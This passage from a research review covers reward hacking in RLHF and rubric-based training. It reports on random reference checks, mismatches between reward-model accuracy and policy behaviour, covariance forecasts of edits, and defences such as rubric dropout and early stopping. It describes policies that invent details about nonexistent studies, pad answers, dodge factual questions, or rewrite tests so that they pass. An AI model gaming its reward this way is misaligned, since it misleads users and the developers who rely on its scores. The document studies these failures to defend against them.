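The gap is the reward model's score minus the reference score. τ is a tolerance that the gap exceeded for 10% of the starting policy's answers, and F sets the size of the penalty. The researchers raised p from 2% to 20% and lowered F from 50 to 5, which kept p · F at 1.

Frequent mild penalties worked better than rare severe ones. Each tenfold increase in p raised the win rate by about 3.9 points. Checking 2% of answers cut the unsupported share from 41% to 20% but barely improved the answers. The researchers partly blame the large penalties, which let a few penalized answers dominate each update.

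Checking more answers also brings more of the reference's judgement into training. To separate this effect from the penalty's, the researchers checked 5% of answers and used the reference score with no penalty. This raised the win rate by 1.4 points, compared with about 4 points when they added the penalty. They did not repeat the test with 20% of answers checked, where the extra information might matter more.

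The most successful method checked an answer whenever one reward model scored it well above the other. It gave no more improvement per check than random selection, and the number of checks was harder to control. The researchers set the threshold to check 5% of answers, but the share reached 8.2% as the policy changed. They also found 3.7% more answers just below the threshold than a smooth distribution would contain. This resembles the way annotators in the contract models work close to a pass mark, but the evidence is weak because the difference from random checks, which have no threshold to avoid, could be due to chance.

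Each run produced about 307,000 training answers, so checking 5% took roughly 15,000 reference scores. A company using human annotators would probably need more judgements, because one person's preference is noisier than a reference model's score.

### How well test accuracy predicts the policy

Developers usually test a reward model before using it, on pairs of answers labelled to show which is better. RewardBench, a common test set, measures how often the reward model gives the better answer a higher score. RM-Bench includes pairs in which the answer with better content has the less appealing style.

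According to Wang, Zhang and colleagues, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Evan Frick and colleagues, 2025) compared measures of reward model quality with the results of RLHF and found that accuracy on human preferences predicted those results best. Rafailov and colleagues had found no such relationship, but they studied training without a separate reward model.

Wang, Du and colleagues provide a more revealing comparison. They trained two policies, one from each family, against two reward models that both ranked 79.8% of test pairs correctly:

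| Policy and reward model | Unsupported share | Invents details about things that don't exist | Leaves factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen policy, Qwen reward model | 41% | 97% | 10% |
| Qwen policy, Llama reward model | 43% | 17% | 67% |
| Llama policy, Qwen reward model | 61% | 100% | 10% |
| Llama policy, Llama reward model | 66% | 30% | 98% |

Each policy exploited the two reward models to a similar degree but in nearly opposite ways. The Qwen reward model rewarded confident details, so the policies trained against it described nonexistent studies and towns. The Llama reward model rewarded signs of diligence, and the policies trained against it often explained how to look up an answer instead of giving it. The two reward models were equally accurate on the test pairs, so their accuracy did not reveal this difference.

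Making the reward model more accurate still helps. When the researchers trained reward models on more pairs and used them to pick the best of 64 answers, the average unsupported share fell from 42% with 5,000 pairs to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000. Whether the reward model and policy came from the same family mattered much less. Reward models scored answers from their own family about 0.1 standard deviations higher, but a policy from the same family did not gain more by optimising against the reward model.

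### Forecasting the effect of an edit

The forecast by Wang, Zhang and colleagues uses the policy as well as the reward model. Before training, a developer follows these steps:

1. Sample about 16 answers from the current policy for each of a few hundred prompts.
2. Score every answer with the old and new reward models, on the scales that training will use, and call the difference Δr.
3. For each feature f, such as the number of headers, calculate its covariance with Δr among answers to the same prompt, and average over prompts.
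4. Multiply by a constant κ, estimated from an earlier edit.

This is the earlier covariance formula applied to the change in reward, with κ in place of 1/β:

expected change in f = κ · Cov(f, Δr)

Suppose four answers have 0, 4, 8 and 12 headers, and the new reward model changes their scores by +0.3, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. The covariance between header count and score change is −1, so the developer would forecast fewer headers. Forecasting only the direction of the change doesn't require κ.

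In the experiment with planted biases, the covariance method explained 82% of the size of the changes. A rival method, which deleted each feature from existing answers and measured the change in score, explained 50%. The two did about equally well on formatting, but the rival explained only 7% of the changes in length, compared with 84% for the covariance. Answers with more headers are often longer, so a reward model that favours headers can end up rewarding length too. The covariance includes this effect, which deleting the headers from a long answer would miss.

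The researchers then replaced the reward model with three others that were trained on more data or came from another model family, keeping κ from the earlier runs. For seven changes, the method forecast the same direction for every starting policy, and all seven forecasts were correct. The method also explained 66% of the size of the changes.

The same calculation can forecast unsupported reward if a developer has a reference model to measure it. Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranking of six planted edits closely matched the measured ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 means the same order and −1 the reverse). By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77. A developer who ranked these edits by the forecast, or even by a 30-step trial run, would have had a poor guide to their order later in training.

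The ranking changed most after edits that lowered the reward for headers. The policy removed two to three times as many headers as forecast and moved further from its starting point. This reversal did not occur with real replacements of the reward model, which kept the same order throughout. The researchers recommend repeating the calculation during training because the incentives can change as the policy does.

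The method can also forecast unsupported reward well without forecasting quality well. For 13 defences from the earlier study, including the random checks and length penalties, the rank correlation was 0.91 to 0.99 for unsupported reward but only 0.28 to 0.51 for the reference score. The researchers already knew those results when they designed this test, and the whole study used one small policy. The method can still catch an unwanted change in length or formatting with little compute before a full run.

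### Checkable answers

When a task has a correct answer, a developer can replace the reward model with a program that checks the result. Mathematics and coding are the main examples. The reward then no longer depends on annotators' tastes or their habit of favouring answers that are long or agree with them.

Public models show some of the benefit of training on checkable answers. Wang, Du and colleagues examined three series of models at successive stages of training. The share of formatted answers rose by 15 to 24 percentage points when developers trained the models on preferences, then stayed flat when they trained them on checkable answers.

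The check can still be incomplete. Wang, Tian and colleagues point out that it usually covers only the final answer, not the reasoning, so a policy can guess the answer or invent a justification. A coding agent may be able to rewrite the tests. In the experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, training a policy to pass two simple tests made its wrong programs harder for people to detect.

### Scoring answers with rubrics

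For medical advice and similar tasks, developers increasingly use rubrics, lists of weighted criteria for a particular prompt. Some are written by paid experts and others by language models. Another language model, the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets. A rubric for the warfarin question might give five points for naming the bleeding risk, three for telling the user to consult a doctor and two for clear organisation. An answer that met only the first two criteria would score 8 out of 10.

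A rubric makes the grading standard easier to inspect than a single reward score does, but the policy can still exploit gaps in the rubric and mistakes by the judge. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of exploitation in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

To find the judge's mistakes, the Scale AI researchers trained policies against a weak judge and a strong one, then had three more advanced models check the results. Every 25 steps, they looked at criteria the policy had newly met according to its training judge. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three checkers rejected it:

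| Training judge | Wrong credits, medicine | Wrong credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15% to 21%, no clear rise | 19% to 28%, no clear rise |

Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes. They gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion, accepted points that the answer only implied, or accepted a related claim in place of the required one.

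A better judge can't make up for a poor rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the three checkers preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they judged the answers without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% required the judge to check that claims were true or that unwanted material was absent. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could go wrong. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics were somewhat more balanced, but about 76% of their weight still rewarded inclusion. The researchers didn't change the balance and retrain, so they can't show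 that the imbalance caused the decline.

### Defences for rubric training

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge to see how quickly a policy would exploit them. The judge gave a bonus for a feature such as self-praise or particular words. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478.

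Exploitation started sooner when the favoured feature already tended to appear in good answers. Length and formatting often accompany quality, so policies may start exploiting a preference for them early. On HealthBench, ordinary rubric training raised the policy's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

One defence is to vary the rubric during training. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that a trick aimed at one criterion wouldn't always earn a reward. All answers to the same prompt were scored on the same remaining criteria. If a rubric states a requirement twice, dropping half the criteria independently removes both copies only a quarter of the time, so the researchers also tested dropping similar criteria together.

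Without dropout, a stronger judge's score for a medical policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. Dropout raised the average score late in training by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science, but it mostly slowed the decline. For the largest science model, the run without dropout peaked at 67.5%, while the best dropout run averaged 57.4% over the last 200 steps. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have worked better, if the developer could recognise the peak.

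Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to decide when to stop training without paying for stronger judges. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. Training normally narrows this gap. With a weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing within 100 steps of the point where quality peaked, while the training judge's score gave no indication of when to stop. The method can detect when a policy has stopped learning to meet the rubric, but not whether the rubric rewards the wrong things.

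*RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs flaws in the rubric before training, so a developer could combine it with dropout or early stopping.

### Defences that depend on honest labels

Unlike a KL penalty, an ensemble or rubric dropout, relabelling needs new human labels once training begins. It can only correct errors that the new annotators don't share.

The length-biased reward model described earlier gives an answer 0.68 extra points for being the longer one. If careful people check the policy's answers, they will find that padding earned 0.68 undeserved points. If the company instead hires annotators under the same conditions as before, their labels will support the same 0.68 points, and the check will not reveal the error. The company would pay for the second set of labels and might take the agreement as evidence that the reward model was sound.

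The random checks by Wang, Du and colleagues avoided this problem because their reference never got tired or rushed. Human checkers would need enough time and a reason to read each answer. At the $2.50 per careful label used in the earlier pay comparison, 15,000 checks would cost about $38,000, while 100,000 training labels would cost $250,000. A company that can't afford careful work on all its labels might still be able to afford it for checks.

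With rubrics, people are paid to write criteria instead of comparing answers. An expert paid per criterion could earn more by listing obvious facts than by working out how an answer might mislead someone. Mahmoud and colleagues did not study pay, so it is unknown whether paying per criterion contributes to the shortage of criteria that penalise errors. Paying a second expert to write a bad answer that scores well on the rubric could reveal such gaps.
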